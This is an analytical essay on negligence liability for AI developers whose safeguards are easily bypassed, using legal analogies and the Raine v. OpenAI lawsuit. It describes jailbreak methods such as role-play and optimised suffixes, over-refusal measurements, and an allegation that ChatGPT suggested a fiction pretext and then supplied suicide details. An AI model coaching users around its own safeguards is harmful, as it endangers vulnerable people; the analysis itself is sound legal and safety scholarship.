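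Wright also objects on moral grounds that the formula adds up everyone's gains and losses regardless of who gains and who bears the risk. People generally think it unjust to expose others to substantial risks merely for one's own benefit, even when the benefit is larger. He cites research that found judges in British cases asking whether the cost of a precaution was disproportionate to the risk, which is a stricter test for defendants. Under that test, the developer in the example might well have to make the \$5 million fix, since it costs less than twice the expected loss. The \$200,000 filter is a harder case because it costs four times the loss it prevents.

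This objection is strongest where a developer saves money by leaving strangers at greater risk. It is weaker where honest users bear most of the cost, as with the \$5 million in blocked use, because they lose help despite having done nothing wrong. The formula is more useful as a list of what to consider than as a calculation, because nobody knows how many people want to misuse a given model. *Operational Agency* suggests that an AI system's risk assessments could help to estimate P and L, but a classifier's score mostly indicates how dangerous a request looks, not how many people would act on the answer.

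### What safeguards cost honest users

Engineers call the blocking of harmless requests over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) measured it with 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard safety instructions, refused 38 per cent of them outright. The questions are deliberately worded to mislead, so ordinary users would have met far fewer refusals, but the result shows how a developer can make a model look safer by making it less useful.

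The burden of a precaution can fall as methods improve. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to defend against universal jailbreaks. An early version was robust but refused too many harmless requests. A later one increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, although running the model with it took 23.7 per cent more computation. A precaution that would have been unreasonable to demand of a developer one year may therefore be reasonable the next, even if the bypass is just as easy.

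Fixing some easy bypasses would still have serious drawbacks. In CAISI's tests, for example, GLM-5.2 never refused a plain technical request, with no motive given, for an attack on a software flaw. A developer could close that gap immediately by refusing all such requests, but it would lose many of its legitimate users in security. It could instead verify who its users are, but that costs money and reduces their privacy. Role-play poses a milder version of the problem because novelists and game designers use it too.

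Optimised suffixes provide the best historical example of the opposite combination, an attack that was difficult to create but cheap to block. Their first versions looked like gibberish, and language models are good at recognising gibberish. A model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and a standard measure called perplexity summarises how surprising the whole text is:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

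Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gives to each one. Ordinary prose scores low and random-looking strings score high. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) found that a filter based on this score caught all the optimised strings tested, though it also flagged some ordinary requests. Running the filter takes little more computation than having a model read the prompt once.

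For a short time, then, a developer could have blocked one of the most technically demanding attacks with one of the cheapest defences. If it had not done so and someone had used a published string to cause harm, the difficulty of creating the string would have been a poor excuse. But attackers adapted within months. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an automated search that produced readable jailbreaks, which largely got past perplexity filters. The filter was still cheap, but it now prevented less harm. A court would have to judge the developer by what the filter could be expected to achieve when the developer decided whether to use it, so the date of an attack may matter as much as its difficulty.

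### Whether common practice is a defence

A developer whose model falls to a simple trick may reply that every other company's model does too. In 1932, Hand wrote the leading American opinion on this kind of defence, which Whitney abridges for economics students in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank a barge from each tow off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so they missed weather reports that would have led them to take shelter on the way, as other tows did that day. Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owners could say that they had done what most of the industry did.

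The court held the tugs liable anyway. An adequate receiver cost little and offered great protection, and Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He thought courts ultimately decide what prudence requires. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI and argues that negligence depends on reasonable practice, not merely common practice. Choi likewise says that complying with industry standards is not enough if the entire industry falls below an acceptable level of care.

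If all leading models could be bypassed with the same line of role-play and a cheap fix was available, their developers would be in much the same position as the tug owners. A defendant's case can be even weaker if its competitors took a precaution that it did not. Hand said that the lines that had thought radios necessary "were right, and the others too slack". A court could make the same comparison if one developer's model was bypassed with a template that rival models resist.

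Unlike a radio on a tug, though, a stronger filter may stop a chatbot from doing some of its work. A rival model's resistance shows that a defence is possible, but a court would also need to know how that defence affects harmless requests. The developer of the weaker model might have made a defensible choice to serve security researchers or novelists better, but that choice would be harder to defend if the rival's model was just as helpful to them.

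Industry custom matters more when a company falls below it. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. *Operational Agency* describes adversarial testing as already part of the industry's standard of care. However, existing standards give little guidance on how robust a safeguard must be. Choi points out that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure the relevant qualities reliably.

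Because practices are changing quickly, Choi suggests that courts might do better to judge AI developers by customary care, as they do doctors. A developer would then avoid liability if it followed a recognised school of practice, even one that most experts rejected. That would make it harder to blame a company for a bypass that most of its competitors also suffered. He thinks courts could still impose liability for obviously unacceptable practices. Releasing a model without testing whether role-play prompts bypass its safeguards could well be one.

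### When the attacker's act breaks the chain

A superseding cause is an intervening act extraordinary enough to relieve a careless defendant of liability. In *Carroll Towing*, the Second Circuit mentions an earlier case, *The Beeko*, in which boys maliciously untied an unattended boat and it hit another vessel. The judge cleared the boat's owner. Untying a rope takes almost no effort, but that did not by itself make the owner liable. Hand thought the case irrelevant to the *Anna C*, where the danger came from the everyday haste of a crowded harbour.

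Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, apply the idea of a superseding cause to jailbreaks. They imagine someone who finds an elaborate jailbreak, connects the model to social media and uses it to bully vulnerable people. That person might count as a superseding cause, and they suggest that holding such a person liable may make more sense the more elaborate the prompting is. They add that a victim could still argue that the developer was negligent because it should have taken more reasonable precautions against manipulation. They also warn that American courts generally require more than ordinary negligence when speech has led to a death, so an easy bypass might not be enough to establish liability even if it proved carelessness.

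But an elaborate prompt isn't always extraordinary. An attacker may spend days on an intricate prompt using methods that every developer has known about for years. An attack should break the chain of causation when the developer had no good reason to expect it, and elaborateness is only a rough sign of that. The argument for breaking the chain is clearer when someone has retrained the model. Choi thinks developers have a stronger argument that harm was unforeseeable when somebody else has retrained the model and it behaves substantially differently, but also notes that courts have sometimes found hijackers foreseeable. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), an article mainly about criminal law, compares jailbreaking to a rule in American product cases under which the injured person must prove that nobody substantially altered the product after its sale. The comparison suits a modified copy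 of a model better than a chatbot that received an unusual message.

A more basic problem with treating a jailbreak as a superseding cause is that the danger of misuse is what makes weak safeguards careless. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, says that a third person's act, even a crime, does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act was what made the defendant negligent. Under nuclear law, according to Kierans and colleagues, operators likewise remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators failed to provide adequate security.

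The defence therefore has a limited role. A developer that failed to guard against role-play should not be able to argue that the role-player broke the chain of causation. A developer that guarded well against all the attacks it could reasonably expect, but fell to the specialists' five-week effort, might not need the defence, because it may not have been careless in the first place. The defence matters most when a developer neglected common attacks but an extraordinary one caused the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect that if a court allows a suit over misuse to proceed, the jury will decide whether the developer took adequate care against the particular misuse that occurred.

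The attacker's actual ability also matters to factual causation, the question of whether the injury would have happened without the developer's carelessness. Suppose an expert uses a one-line role-play to get the recipe for the gas. The developer could argue that fixing the weakness would only have delayed the expert by a few hours. That argument is much weaker if the attacker has no technical background, since he would probably have given up. So the attacker's skill can affect whether a lack of care made a difference, even though it doesn't measure the developer's care. Records of the conversation could help settle this, and *Acting with AI* makes such logs the main evidence for dividing responsibility between developer and user. A log that shows 30 failed attempts before the successful one would suggest a persistent attacker who might have found another route.

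### Blame and luck

The argument can also be made on moral grounds, without legal doctrine. People usually blame someone for harm that the person could have foreseen and avoided with reasonable effort. An easy bypass is often foreseeable, but whether the developer could reasonably have avoided it depends on what the fix would have required. Who attacks the system is largely outside the developer's control.

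Suppose two developers release models with the same weakness after the same amount of testing. A poisoner finds the weakness in one model, while nobody with bad intentions ever tries the other. Most people would feel angrier with the first developer. Thomas Nagel describes a similar case in *Moral Luck* (1979), in which a truck driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. People hold him responsible for a death if a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, but only for neglecting his brakes if no child appears. Nagel thought that people are committed both to blaming others only for what they control and to letting results affect blame, and he saw no neat solution to the conflict.

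Several philosophers have tried to explain the conflict away. Michael Zimmerman, in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), holds that the two drivers are equally blameworthy, though the unlucky one is to blame for more things. Norvin Richards, in *Luck and Desert* (1986), argues that luck affects what others can know about how much blame a person deserves, not the amount deserved. An accident reveals bad brakes that nobody would otherwise have noticed. Susan Wolf, in *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001), agrees that equally careless people deserve equal blame from others, but thinks that someone who has caused harm should accept a special responsibility for it.

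If Zimmerman or Richards is right, blame should depend on how much effort the bypass required, not on how much the attacker who happened to find it used. Testers can estimate the required effort for both models before anyone is hurt, so the developer that nobody attacked can still be criticised. Negligence law works differently, because it compensates injuries and ignores risks that never materialise. In Choi's example, a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone may get a ticket but won't be found negligent. Wolf's view fits negligence law better, since it gives the developer whose model did the damage a reason to pay for it without making it a worse developer than the other.

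Luck also plays a smaller part in harm from easy bypasses than the story of the two developers suggests. A company that offers a model to millions of people knows that some will try to misuse it. In the invented example above, 600 people a year could use the easy bypass, and each use had a 1 per cent chance of causing harm. The chance of a year without harm is therefore 0.99 to the power of 600, or about 0.2 per cent. The chance is about 90 per cent for the hard bypass, which ten people could use. The developer with the hard bypass could call a first injury bad luck, which the other developer could hardly do, but it would still have to explain why it hadn't installed the \$20,000 filter.

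## Where else does the law ask how easily a protection can be defeated?

For factory machines, medicine bottles, safes, DVDs and smart cards, judges and regulators have had to decide whom a protection should stop, how to measure its resistance and what should follow when it fails. The table compares their answers and adds European data protection law, which covers break-ins by hackers.

| Field | Assumed attacker | What counts | Legal effect |
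|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guards | Workers and employers in a hurry | Whether people can defeat the guard by hand or with everyday objects | The EU bars machines with easily bypassed guards; New York usually protects a maker whose customer destroys a sound guard |
| Child-resistant packaging | Children of about four | The share who open it within ten minutes | Sellers of listed products must use packaging that passes |
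| Safes | Skilled burglars | Minutes of attack with specified tools | Mostly insurance terms, but some rules set minimum times |
| Copy protection | Ordinary users and pirates | Whether the lock controls access in normal use | People who break it, or supply the means, are liable |
| Security certification | Anyone from amateurs to teams of experts | Points for time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment | The product gets or loses a certificate |
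| Data breaches | Hackers | Whether security suited the risk | The organisation must prove that it did |

### Machine guards

Factory workers sometimes disable machine guards that slow them down, and sometimes their employers do it for them. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, therefore requires that guards "not be easy to by-pass or render non-operational". Fixed guards must be removable only with tools. Manufacturers have to allow for any misuse that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour", so they must plan for an ordinary worker trying to meet a quota. The machines' control systems must meet a stricter standard and, where the risks call for it, withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders.

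The Regulation does not quantify "easy". *Safety of machinery* (2024), the International Organization for Standardization's standard ISO 14119, comes closer. It covers interlocks, devices that stop a machine from running while its guard is open. Designers have to consider any reasonably foreseeable way of defeating an interlock by hand or with readily available objects, such as screwdrivers, coins, adhesive tape, string and wire.

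This test has no time limit. If a worker can fool a switch with a coin, it doesn't matter that he needed an afternoon to think of it. A trick that requires a specially made part probably falls outside the definition, even if fitting the part takes a few seconds. The standard therefore depends more on sophistication, and above all on access to the means, than on effort. It also treats uncontrolled spare keys and master keys as readily available objects. Anyone can use a copy left lying around, however hard the key was to cut, and the same is true of a jailbreak template posted on social media.

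Engineers also try to remove the reason for defeating a guard. ISO (2007), an amendment to an earlier edition, tied the strength of the measures to how likely people were to attempt a defeat and how much danger it would expose them to. It added that alternative ways of operating the machine could remove the temptation. Similarly, the EU rules require guards to obstruct the view of the work as little as possible, and they allow a machine that has to run with its guard open to do so in a special mode, for example at reduced risk and only while the operator keeps holding the control. A chatbot that refuses too many harmless requests likewise gives honest users a reason to learn jailbreaks, and a separate mode for verified security professionals might remove that reason.

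These rules decide what manufacturers may sell. Once somebody is hurt, a court also has to consider who disabled the guard, and New York's highest court has favoured manufacturers on this question. In 1971 Gerald Robinson, who was 17 and had been in the job for about three weeks, caught his hand in a plastic-moulding machine. Its maker, Reed-Prentice, had fitted a gate that kept hands out while the machine was running. Robinson's employer had cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window because it moulded beads onto a continuous cord, which was impossible with the gate intact.

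Reed-Prentice knew about this practice. Its representatives had seen holes in the employer's other machines, and the company had written to complain about them while refusing to change the design. Cooke (1980), writing for the majority in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, nevertheless held that the company was not liable in negligence or strict liability. A manufacturer has to sell a safe machine, but it does not have to make the safety features impossible to circumvent. If a customer substantially alters the machine by destroying a key safety feature, the manufacturer is not responsible, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

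Judge Fuchsberg, dissenting, pointed to expert testimony that either of two changes would have made the \$28,000 machine safe for moulding beads, one costing \$200 and the other \$400 to \$500. The company would have struggled to defend itself under the Hand formula, because the fixes were cheap and the likely injury was serious. The majority accepted that design cases involve this kind of balancing, but applied it to the machine as sold and attributed the hole to someone else's decision.

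An AI developer has a better analogy to *Robinson* when somebody retrains an open-weight model until it stops refusing than when somebody jailbreaks it. Both people defeat a safety feature on purpose, but a jailbreak does not alter the model.

The New York Court of Appeals made an important exception in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), in which a forklift accident had left a worker quadriplegic. According to the lower court's opinion, he complained, among other things, that the overhead guard was "non-welded" and "easily removable". The manufacturer asked the courts to dismiss the case because of *Robinson*, but they refused, since there was evidence that it had deliberately built the forklift to be usable without the guard. A dissenting judge in the lower court thought that this made no difference, because a manufacturer had no duty to add a backup device even if it could foresee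 that users would get round the first one.

Easy removal mattered in *Lopez* because a guard that lifts off suggests that the maker expected people to work without it, but easy removal alone did not decide the case. Similarly, a developer that let app builders turn off a safety filter with one setting would find it harder to blame one who did so.

A company also gets less protection under *Robinson* if its safety feature was poor to begin with. In *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (Abdus-Salaam, 2014), a 16-year-old girl lost most of an arm when a post-hole digger caught her jacket. The digger's plastic shield had broken up after years of hitting the ground, and the digger's owner had thrown it away. Replacing it would have cost \$40 and taken half an hour. But an engineer at the manufacturer knew that the shield sometimes touched the ground, and nobody had tested whether it could survive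 that. The court let an \$8.8 million verdict stand, with 35 per cent of the fault on the distributor, 30 per cent on the manufacturer and 30 per cent on the owner.

The lone dissenter, Judge Smith, objected that every design case requires proof of negligence, so a defence available only to careful manufacturers would be worthless. The majority answered that the owner had not destroyed a working shield, because ordinary use had already ruined it. This makes *Hoover* a useful precedent for chatbots whose refusals weaken over a long, innocent conversation. A developer that knows people talk to its chatbot for weeks but tests it only with single messages has made much the same mistake as the shield's designers.

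### Child-resistant packaging

American packaging law, which covers medicines and many household chemicals, comes closest to a numerical standard of resistance. Under the federal regulations published on eCFR, testers use groups of 50 children aged 42 to 51 months. They give each child a closed package and ask the child to open it. If a child hasn't opened it after five minutes, the testers demonstrate how, without explaining the movements. They also tell the children that they may use their teeth, unless both children in a pair have already tried that, and then give them another five minutes.

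In tests of child-resistant packaging, at least 85 per cent of the children must fail to open the package before they are shown how, and at least 80 per cent must fail over the full ten minutes. A package can therefore pass even if one child in five opens it. Lawmakers have accepted that no closure will stop every child, and a single opening does not show that the manufacturer broke the rules.

The test also covers both discovery and reuse. In the first five minutes, the children have to work out how to open the package themselves, and in the second five, they can copy an adult who has shown them how. They sit in pairs and may watch each other throughout, so some copying happens before the demonstration. A closure that resisted children only because they had not seen how to open it would do well at first and fail after the demonstration. Many jailbreak tests have no equivalent of the demonstration,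 so they provide little evidence about reuse.

Chance could easily affect a result based on 50 children, so the test proceeds in stages. Over the full ten minutes, up to 5 openings count as a pass, 15 or more as a failure, and anything between means that another 50 children must try. The testers stop at 200 children, when 40 openings are still a pass and 41 are a failure. Suppose that one child in five can open a package, which is exactly the permitted limit. If the children act independently, the chance of 5 or fewer openings in the first group is

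$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{50}{k}(0.2)^k(0.8)^{50-k} \approx 0.05$$

A borderline package therefore has little chance of passing on the first group alone and will usually need more testing. Jailbreak testers could borrow this method, but their attempts are rarely independent because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal.

When a product comes in individual units, such as tablets in a blister pack, testers record a failure if a child gets at enough units to seriously injure or sicken a 25-pound child, or at more than eight units, whichever number is lower. A comparable rule for AI would disregard a jailbreak that produced a harmless fragment of a recipe and count one that produced enough of it to be dangerous.

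The regulations also require that adults can use the packaging. At least 90 per cent of a panel of 100 older adults must be able to open the package within five minutes, then open and properly close another within one minute. The panel used to consist of people aged 18 to 45, but *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995), from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), replaced them with people aged 50 to 70. The change was partly meant to reduce child poisonings. Older adults who struggle to remove a cap may leave it off, and CPSC expected more people to use child-resistant packages properly if they were easy to open.

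The American rules require manufacturers to pass the adult panel, so they cannot make up for frustrated adults by stopping more children. For AI, the adult panel corresponds to a test of over-refusal. A developer under a similar rule would have to report how many harmful requests got through and how many legitimate ones the model refused, and could fail on either.

CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* explains that the Commission can require special packaging only if suitable technology exists or can be developed. Companies may sell one size of most regulated products in an ordinary package, labelled for households without young children, if they also supply popular sizes in special packaging. Nobody approves a package in advance. The company that fills it with the product must certify that it passes, even if another firm made the empty container. Under a similar rule for AI, a company offering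 a chatbot would be responsible for a safety filter it had bought from a supplier. Commission staff also recommend new tests after complaints or changes in materials, and a developer that retrained its model would have at least as good a reason to test again.

### Safes

Manufacturers sell safes by how long they resist attack, and nobody expects a safe to be impossible to open. UL 687, the main American standard for burglary-resistant safes, defines each rating by a number of minutes and a list of tools. A TL-15 safe must resist 15 minutes of attack on its door with common hand tools, drills and similar equipment. A TL-30 safe must resist 30 minutes against a longer list that includes power saws, and the top ratings add cutting torches and explosives. Only the time testers spend working on the safe counts, and they may study the manufacturer's drawings beforehand.

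The TL-15 rating measures how long skilled people need to break into a safe once they have a plan, and it reflects little of the effort of planning the attack. Most burglars would take longer. A safe that keeps real burglars out for 20 minutes has met its TL-15 rating, even if they then get the money.

The European standard EN 1143-1 combines time and tools in a single score. In simplified form, the resistance of a safe is

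$$V = \sum_i c_i t_i + \sum_i B_i$$

where $t_i$ is the number of minutes for which the testers use tool *i*, $c_i$ is a coefficient that is higher for more powerful tools, and $B_i$ is a fixed number of points for using that tool at all. If testers needed ten minutes with a tool whose coefficient was 5 and whose fixed value was 7, the attack would score 57 resistance units. A Grade I safe has to reach 30 units before testers make a small opening and 50 before they gain full access. Grade V requires 180 and 270.

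The formula shows how a regulator could combine different kinds of effort, such as an expert's hours and a program's computation. The result depends heavily on the weights. Somebody has to decide that a minute with one tool counts as much as five with another, and a different decision could move a safe up a grade.

Most of the consequences are contractual, because insurers limit how much they will cover in a safe of a given grade. But some public rules set minimum times directly. US drug regulations require many companies that store the most tightly controlled drugs in a safe or steel cabinet to use one that resists forced entry for 10 man-minutes, surreptitious entry for 30 man-minutes and manipulation of the lock for 20 man-hours. This is a pure example of the threshold claim, with a separate threshold for each kind of attack, and a safe must meet all three.

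A ten-minute delay is useful mainly because it gives time for an alarm to sound or for a guard or the police to intervene. Similarly, a chatbot's resistance is more useful if the company monitors accounts and bans people who keep trying to bypass its safeguards. The same resistance protects less in an open-weight model, because an attacker can work on a private copy for months without anyone noticing.

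### Copy protection

The American and European rules on copy protection use the word "effective", and people have gone to court over whether a protection can still be effective when everybody knows how to defeat it. Most of these disputes concern the Content Scramble System (CSS), which film studios used to encrypt DVDs. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and others released DeCSS, a small program that removed the encryption, and copies soon spread across the internet.

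The film studios sued an American hacker magazine that had posted the program. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), the defendants argued that CSS was too weak to control access "effectively", but Judge Lewis Kaplan disagreed. Under American law, a measure is effective if, in the ordinary course of its operation, people need the copyright owner's authority to get at the work, however weak the measure is. Kaplan thought that the defendants' reading would protect only measures that nobody could break, which don't need legal protection. In *321 Studios v. MGM* (2004), another American judge considered the argument that the keys to CSS had become easy to find online. She compared it to saying that a deadbolt is not a lock because skeleton keys are sold on the black market.

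A Finnish court came to the opposite conclusion. Two men had published information about how to get round CSS and reported themselves to the police to test the law. European copyright law treats a measure as effective if it "achieves the protection objective", and in 2007 the Helsinki District Court found that CSS no longer did, because free programs for removing it had been widely available since 1999 and some computer systems came with one installed. The court acquitted both men. On its reasoning, a lock can lose its legal protection by becoming widely broken, but the Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed the decision the following year.

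These rulings offer developers little reassurance. In copyright cases, courts decide whether a lock deserves protection from the person who breaks it, and a weak lock may deserve that as much as a strong one. In negligence cases, they decide whether the lock's owner took enough care of other people, and the easy availability of a skeleton key is relevant to that. A developer could therefore be at fault even if the jailbreaker also did wrong.

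One limit on the American rule does apply to AI safeguards. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer company claimed that a digital handshake between printer and cartridge controlled access to the printer's software. The appeals court disagreed because anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory. It compared the handshake to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has none. Similarly, if a chatbot resists elaborate jailbreaks but gives the same instructions in response to a plain technical request, evidence of that resistance should count for little.

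### Security certification

The Common Criteria, an international system for certifying the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, has the most developed method for scoring how hard an attack is. Evaluators look for ways to break the product and score each one on five factors: the time it takes, and the expertise, knowledge of the product, access to it and equipment that the attacker needs. In version 3.1 of the evaluation methodology, a total of 0 to 9 points means an attacker with "Basic" potential could succeed. The next bands are Enhanced-Basic (10 to 13), Moderate (14 to 19), High (20 to 24) and Beyond High (25 or more).

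The method is easy to apply to the earlier examples, although it was not designed for chatbots. The table shows scores for the one-line role-play, the specialists' five-week attack and the universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that took UK testers six hours to develop.

| Factor | One-line role-play | Five-week attack | Six-hour attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A few minutes: 0 | Over a month: 7 | Under a day: 0 |
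| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 0 | 27 | 6 |
| Attack potential | Basic | Beyond High | Basic |

Role-play predictably scores zero. The six-hour jailbreak still counts as Basic, even though only a few professionals could have built it, because an attack that takes less than a day gets no points for time and expertise alone cannot raise it above the lowest band. A product that a Basic attack can defeat earns no resistance rating, so some of the best-defended AI models of 2026 would fail by the standards of smart cards.

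The five-week attack scores high largely because the developer monitored its users and kept closing the attackers' accounts, which made access "difficult". That rating adds ten points, more than the time or the expertise. But an evaluator might reasonably rate access "moderate" (4 points), since the specialists could keep opening accounts, and might count their software as standard equipment (0 points). The total would then be 17, and the attack would drop from Beyond High to Moderate. A court that relied on such a score would need to hear how the evaluator reached it.

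If the specialists publish their prompt, an amateur can paste it into the chatbot within minutes, and his attack scores zero. European certification bodies partly address this in their guidance for smart cards. Evaluators score the first successful attack and its later repetition separately, then add the two scores. The developer gets some credit if a weakness is hard to find, but the total is still lower if the attack is easy to repeat. This method may be generous to chatbot developers, because repeating an attack on a smart card usually requires the card itself and often laboratory equipment.

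Certification is mostly voluntary. Manufacturers choose which level to aim for, and buyers decide what they need. Some laws, however, require a certificate for particular products, such as devices that create the most trusted kind of electronic signature in the EU. A certificate lets a customer or a judge compare the resistance the manufacturer promised with the attack that happened, but it does not settle whether the manufacturer was negligent.

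### When hackers get through

European data protection law deals most directly with whether a successful attack proves that the defences were inadequate. In 2019 hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and the personal data of more than six million people appeared online. One of those people sued the agency for about €500, saying she feared somebody would misuse her data. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, requires organisations to have security "appropriate" to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost of the measures. A Bulgarian court asked the EU Court of Justice how to apply this requirement after a hack.

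The Court ruled in December 2023, in case C-340/21, that a break-in does not by itself prove that security was inappropriate, because the GDPR requires organisations to manage risk, not eliminate it. National judges have to examine the actual measures and risks, but the organisation, not the person suing, has to prove that the measures were appropriate. The organisation also can't avoid paying merely because a criminal did the damage. It has to show that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the harm.

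This combination would suit jailbreak cases well. It doesn't treat every bypass as proof of fault, and it accounts for the fact that the developer holds most of the evidence about safeguards. A victim can rarely find out which attacks the developer tested, what the results were or why it rejected a stronger filter, but the developer can easily produce the records.

In ordinary negligence cases, however, the victim normally has to prove the lack of care. The Court based its ruling on the GDPR's principle of accountability, which requires organisations to be able to show that they comply. The ruling would apply directly if a jailbreak made a chatbot reveal personal data that the company was responsible for protecting. It would not apply to the victims of the toxic gas unless lawmakers or judges adopted a similar rule for them.

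### What carries over to AI models

Regulators in these fields usually decide in advance whom a protection has to stop. A medicine bottle has to resist most four-year-olds, and it isn't defective just because a determined teenager can open it. AI developers rarely make such a specific commitment. If they did, a court could more easily tell whether a bypassed safeguard was meant to stop the attacker who defeated it. A company could abuse this by choosing a weak attacker, which is why regulators rather than manufacturers set the ages of the children a bottle must resist.

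The adult panel could also be used in testing AI safeguards, as could the practice of showing the attacker how to defeat the protection before the test is over. Fixed pass marks are harder to apply. Four-year-olds are no better at opening bottles than they were in 1995, so an old test result is still informative if the packaging hasn't changed. But jailbreakers share techniques and have software that improves every few months, so a model's score could be out of date before a lawsuit over it begins.

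The biggest difference is that physical attacks have to be repeated. A burglar who opens one TL-15 safe in 15 minutes must spend about the same time on the next, while an attacker can copy a prompt. If finding a bypass takes *D* hours, each use takes *r* hours and people use it *n* times, the average effort per use is

$$\bar{e}(n) = \frac{D}{n} + r$$

Suppose the specialists' five weeks amount to 200 hours of work and each later use takes 15 minutes. The first use takes just over 200 hours, but if 1,000 people use the jailbreak, the average falls to 27 minutes. Opening 1,000 safes at 15 minutes each would take burglars 250 hours, and they would have to travel to each one. The time needed for the first attack is therefore a much better measure of security for safes than for chatbots, unless the developer can keep the jailbreak from spreading.

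The maker of the moulding machine had no practical way to change machines it had already sold, and the New York court judged its design as of the day of sale. A company that runs its own model, by contrast, can block a published jailbreak for every user at once, perhaps within hours, so it is reasonable to judge the company partly by how quickly it does so. The developer of an open-weight model can't patch downloaded copies. Its position is more like that of the film studios after DeCSS appeared, when millions of discs and players already depended on the broken encryption.

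## How do AI lawsuits and AI laws treat easy and hard bypasses?

Courts have ruled on how easily people could get song lyrics, book passages and sexual images out of AI models. The lawsuits over deaths and injuries contain the fullest arguments about whether an easy bypass shows fault, but so far only the two sides' lawyers have made them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by their lawyers at Edelson PC, includes claims for negligence and strict product liability.

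The lawyers say that when Raine asked about suicide methods, ChatGPT offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing, and added that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked a more specific question, it gave him crisis resources, but after he replied that he was working on a fictional character, it gave him the details. They argue that the chatbot had taught him how to get round its safeguards while recognising that he was probably asking for himself. If so, the bypass was one-line role-play that ChatGPT had suggested to him.

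Raine's family says that he often used no pretext, and that ChatGPT kept the conversation going after he told it about several suicide attempts. OpenAI's moderation software allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. A company can hardly argue that a user hid his intentions if its own software detected them. However, fewer than half of the flagged messages scored above 50 per cent, so ending every flagged conversation would presumably have cut off many users who were not at risk.

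Edelson PC also allege that OpenAI weakened the safeguard on purpose. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly told the model to stay in such conversations and give users space to feel heard. In February 2025 the company allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care instead. If a jury accepts this, the easy bypass resulted from OpenAI's own decision, and the family would not need to show that better testing would have found it. OpenAI could respond that a flat refusal harms honest users because it may leave a distressed person with nobody to talk to. But that would only justify continuing the conversation, and the model could do that without supplying information about methods.

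OpenAI filed its defence in November 2025. *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports that the company attributed Adam Raine's death to his misuse of ChatGPT and called that misuse unauthorised and unforeseeable, among other things. The company said he should not have used the chatbot without parental consent or bypassed its protective measures. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* adds that OpenAI accuses him of breaking its rule against bypassing safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the company claims he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

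OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It says that the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown signs of risk for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company also claims he had looked for information about suicide elsewhere. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the family's original complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

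The argument about causation doesn't depend on how easy the bypass was. The argument about the terms of use doesn't either, because a rule against bypassing a safeguard doesn't make the safeguard stronger. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objects that OpenAI is blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

How easy a bypass was matters most when the developer claims that the misuse was unforeseeable. California's standard jury instruction on product misuse requires the defendant to prove that the misuse was so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable. OpenAI would struggle to prove that about a user who pretended to be writing fiction, especially if the user was following a pretext that its own chatbot had suggested.

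The 100 referrals could help either side. They show that the safeguard worked to some extent, and a jury might see them as evidence of care. They also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger and then continued the conversation. The number means little without the total number of chats, and Edelson PC put Raine's use at more than 300 chats a day by April 2025.

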